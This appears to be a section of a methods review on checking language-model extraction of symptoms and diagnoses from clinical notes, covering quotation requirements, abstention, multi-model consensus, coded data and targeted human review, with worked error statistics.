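Training helped the small model most. For symptoms that doctors describe in standard words, the rules did as well as the best model, so a clinic that needs to detect only those symptoms may not need a language model.

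The main drawback is the time physicians spend labelling notes. A trained model also learns the habits of the physician who labelled them. If that physician reads "Diarrhea, nausea negative" as a denial of both symptoms, the model will probably do the same at a clinic where doctors mean something else by it. About 80% of the notes mentioned COVID-19, which could have made the model unreliable for other illnesses. The trained 27B model scored almost the same on notes that didn't mention COVID-19 as on those that did, but only 31 test notes didn't mention it, and all the notes came from the same few clinics.

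### Asking for a quotation

Models sometimes report findings that have no basis in the text. *“I Know Where to Look,” But Does the LLM?* (2026) describes a model that returned findings from passages with no relevant evidence until the researchers told it to output nothing in such cases. A stricter remedy is to require a quotation from the note for every positive answer.

*VERGE* (2026), a system that looks for symptoms of colorectal cancer in younger adults, checks each quotation in two stages. It first compares the quotation with the note to confirm that it appears there. A language model then checks whether the finding is clinically valid, and the system sends doubtful findings back for correction. The second stage is needed because a model can cite a real quotation for a wrong finding. For example, "Father had MI at 60" appears in the fictional admission note, but it isn't evidence that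 the daughter had a heart attack.

The quotations a model gives as evidence often don't fully support its claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with questions about clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 gave word-for-word quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. This percentage may be different when a model only answers yes or no about one disease. In *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care*, a model in German nursing homes attached an excerpt from the nursing notes to each suggestion, but experts still rejected 10% of its suggestions about mobility and daily life and 21% of those about medical history.

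Quoting the health record makes a model's false positives quicker to check, but it doesn't help find false negatives, because a model that overlooks a disease quotes no evidence of it.

### Allowing the answer "uncertain"

Letting models abstain instead of answering yes or no could separate doubtful cases from clear ones, but models seldom use the option. In the cardiac registry study, the model declined to answer about 1% of the questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested models on medical questions from which the researchers had removed information. Human reviewers agreed with 71% of the models' abstentions, but the models abstained in only 13% of the cases where the reviewers thought they should.

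More accurate models do not necessarily abstain more often. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), models graded written answers to medical questions, and the two whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained. A hospital that relies on the model to abstain when it is uncertain will therefore miss many errors.

### Two models in consensus

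Another way to find doubtful cases is to compare two model answers and see whether they agree. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* tested this on notes about patients taking trofinetide, a drug that often causes diarrhea. The system ran Claude Opus 4.6 twice on each note, prompting it once as an expert in clinical text and once as a gastroenterologist. It counted diarrhea as present only if both answers were yes.

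Nurses and neurologists had labelled 56 patients in periods of about six months, which gave 183 labels.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text expert alone | 78.5% |
| Gastroenterologist alone | 79.2% |
| Both must say yes | 79.6% |
| Both must say yes, with a stricter definition of diarrhea | 84.2% |

Requiring agreement doubled the number of model runs and changed only 2 of the 183 answers compared with the better single prompt. The stricter definition, which counted diarrhea only if it caused ongoing concern or a change in treatment, cut false positives from 21 to 12 and lost one true positive. This improvement could be due to chance, and the researchers chose the definition using the same labels used to score it. Answering yes for every six-month visit and no for every other visit, without reading the notes, would have scored 82.5%.

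Almost half of the 29 remaining errors were cases near the severity threshold, such as diarrhea that medicine partly controlled. The reviewers judged these cases one by one, while the model applied the same threshold to everyone. The errors included both false positives and false negatives, so raising or lowering the threshold would have fixed some errors and introduced others.

Agreement between the two prompts was also a poor sign that a positive answer was right. In an earlier round with 189 labels, the system was right 84% of the time when both answers were no, 73% when they differed and 52% when both were yes. The prompts used the same model and almost the same definition, so they tended to count the same mild cases as positive. The Rett researchers recommend that a person check the positive answers, even when both prompts agree.

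Models from different companies may make more varied errors. In *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026) ran models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 30 German reports about multiple sclerosis and accepted an answer if at least two models gave it. Each model alone differed from the reference standard on 52 to 60 of about 540 answers. The consensus differed on 36, and the researchers judged 8 of those to be real errors, or 1.48% of all answers. These results overstate how well the system would work in practice, because the researchers did not count an answer as wrong when no two models agreed, and they had refined the prompt on the same 30 reports.

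Voting among repeated runs of one small model helps less. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) reports that voting among runs of Llama 3 8B on heart surgery notes raised accuracy on leaking mitral valves from 70% to 74% but left accuracy on the heart's pumping function unchanged at 94%.

Disagreement between models can also be a false alarm. *From API to Action* compared four models on reports of clinical trials. The models agreed less than half the time on which part of the body each treatment targeted, yet their average accuracy was between 93.7% and 98.9%. They had often used different words for the same thing. A check for disagreement cannot find the errors that all the models shared, which were rare but most needed a human reader.

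### Adding codes, laboratory results and drugs

Coded data are more useful as a check because they can contain facts that the notes leave out. *LLM and CQL computable phenotypes for myocarditis* compared a database query with a language model on the records of patients with possible myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The query had an F1-score of 0.88 on blood tests for heart damage but only 0.02 on symptoms, which doctors seldom code. The model scored 0.72 on the blood tests and 0.90 on symptoms. An enhanced query scored 0.88 and 0.91, but it and the model each classified 23 of the 25 test patients correctly.

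Diagnosis codes miss many cases, so a missing code is weak evidence that a patient does not have the condition. Murin combined codes with model answers by counting a matching code as a vote for the condition and ignoring a missing one.

The researcher also has to decide whether one source is enough or both must agree. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, the model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the codes have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%. If the two make independent errors, the results are:

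| Rule | Cases found | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Code present | 60 | 18 | 77% |
| Either one | 96 | 106 | 48% |
| Both | 54 | 2 | 96% |

Coders and the model seldom make independent errors, because they read the same notes. A misleading mention can lead them to the same mistake, so "both" would usually include more than 2 false positives.

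### Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer

In an invented example of human review, a model reads the records of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and marks each answer as confident or uncertain. If it had to answer yes or no for every patient, it would make 42 errors.

| Model's answer | Patients | Patients with the disease | Errors without review | Charts read per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
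| Confident yes | 70 | 60 | 10 | 7 |
| Uncertain | 80 | 32 | 24 | 3 |
| Confident no | 850 | 8 | 8 | 106 |

A reviewer who reads the 80 uncertain charts and makes no mistakes removes 24 errors. The other 18 remain because they are in charts the model classified confidently. If half of the 24 errors were false positives and half were false negatives, sensitivity rises from 80% to 92% and positive predictive value from 78% to 90%. Reading the 80 charts takes two working weeks at an hour per chart, as in the Alberta chart review. Reading the 70 confident positives as well would remove 10 more errors. Finding the last 8 would require reading another 850 charts.

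The benefit depends on how well the model's uncertainty matches its errors. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, estimate uncertainty from the reviewers' past decisions and not from the model's own confidence. Their model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether each change in a myeloma patient's drugs began a new stage of treatment. For each answer, they estimated the chance of an error from similar answers that clinicians had already reviewed:

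chance of error = (number overturned + 4 × starting estimate) / (number reviewed + 4)

If the starting estimate is 30%, with the weight of four reviews, and clinicians have overturned 4 of 10 similar answers, the chance of error is (1.2 + 4)/(4 + 10), or about 37%. The starting estimate matters less as reviews accumulate. Clinicians first review the patients with the least reliable answers.

The researchers simulated this with 136 patients whom clinicians had already reviewed, aiming to reduce the share of patients with any remaining error to 5%.

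| How the reviewer chooses patients | Share of patients to review |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| By past corrections | 44.6% |
| With perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

The new method reduced the clinicians' work by more than a quarter compared with using the model's stated confidence, but they still had to review almost half of the patients. The errors were concentrated in unusual treatment histories. Repeats of the same drugs made up 6% of the changes but 23% of the errors, while switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the changes and 5% of the errors. Clinicians often settled such cases using context that was not explicit in the record.

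### Which errors can the user accept?

In screening, missing a patient usually does more harm than an unnecessary check, so a hospital can count a patient as positive if either the model or the codes flag them, and have a person review the positives. Graded ratings let the hospital adjust the balance between missed patients and unnecessary checks by moving the cut-off. In their tutorial, which uses such ratings, Saha and Edgcomb chose the cut-off that maximises sensitivity + specificity − 1, which gives both measures equal weight. The tutorial puts sensitivity first for suicide risk, so a lower cut-off would fit its aim better.

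A research cohort usually needs precision, because patients without the disease dilute the results. Requiring both a diagnosis code and a note that indicates the disease achieves this, but it favours patients with well-documented, typical illness. A drug study that recruited this way might provide little evidence about patients whose illness is atypical or poorly documented.

Some researchers already select patients without having anyone review each case. *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, a study of the normal size of the brain's fluid-filled spaces, used a language model to screen 210,761 clinical summaries for dementia and other brain conditions, and excluded patients based on its answers. Wrongly excluding a healthy person does little harm in such a large sample, but missing people with dementia could distort the reference curves,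 because dementia often enlarges these spaces.

The researchers checked 100 summaries and report a sensitivity of 96%, but that figure gives every checked summary the same weight. The model cleared about 193,000 summaries at the first question. Reviewers checked 25 of these and found 2 missed cases. If those 25 were typical, the model missed about 15,000 summaries and correctly flagged about 7,000, so its sensitivity was closer to 32%. Because reviewers checked only 25, it could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 79%.

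False positives and false negatives can cancel out in a prevalence estimate. The system for Rett patients reported diarrhea for 42 of the 183 labels and the experts for 47, for similar overall rates of 23% and 26%. But the errors did not cancel within each period. At six months, the system reported diarrhea in 45.5% of patients and the experts in 63.6%. At 24 months, the system's figure was twice the experts'. The system's results therefore showed a much smaller drop in this side effect over time than the experts' did.

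Errors can't cancel out in the care of one patient. The Rett researchers consider their system suitable for studying groups and finding notes that a person should read, but not for decisions about individuals. A doctor can check a positive answer against its quotation in a few seconds. A negative answer is more dangerous because it may lead the doctor to stop looking. If a model reports no heart attack in the woman with nausea and fatigue, the doctor still has to look at her electrocardiogram and troponin.
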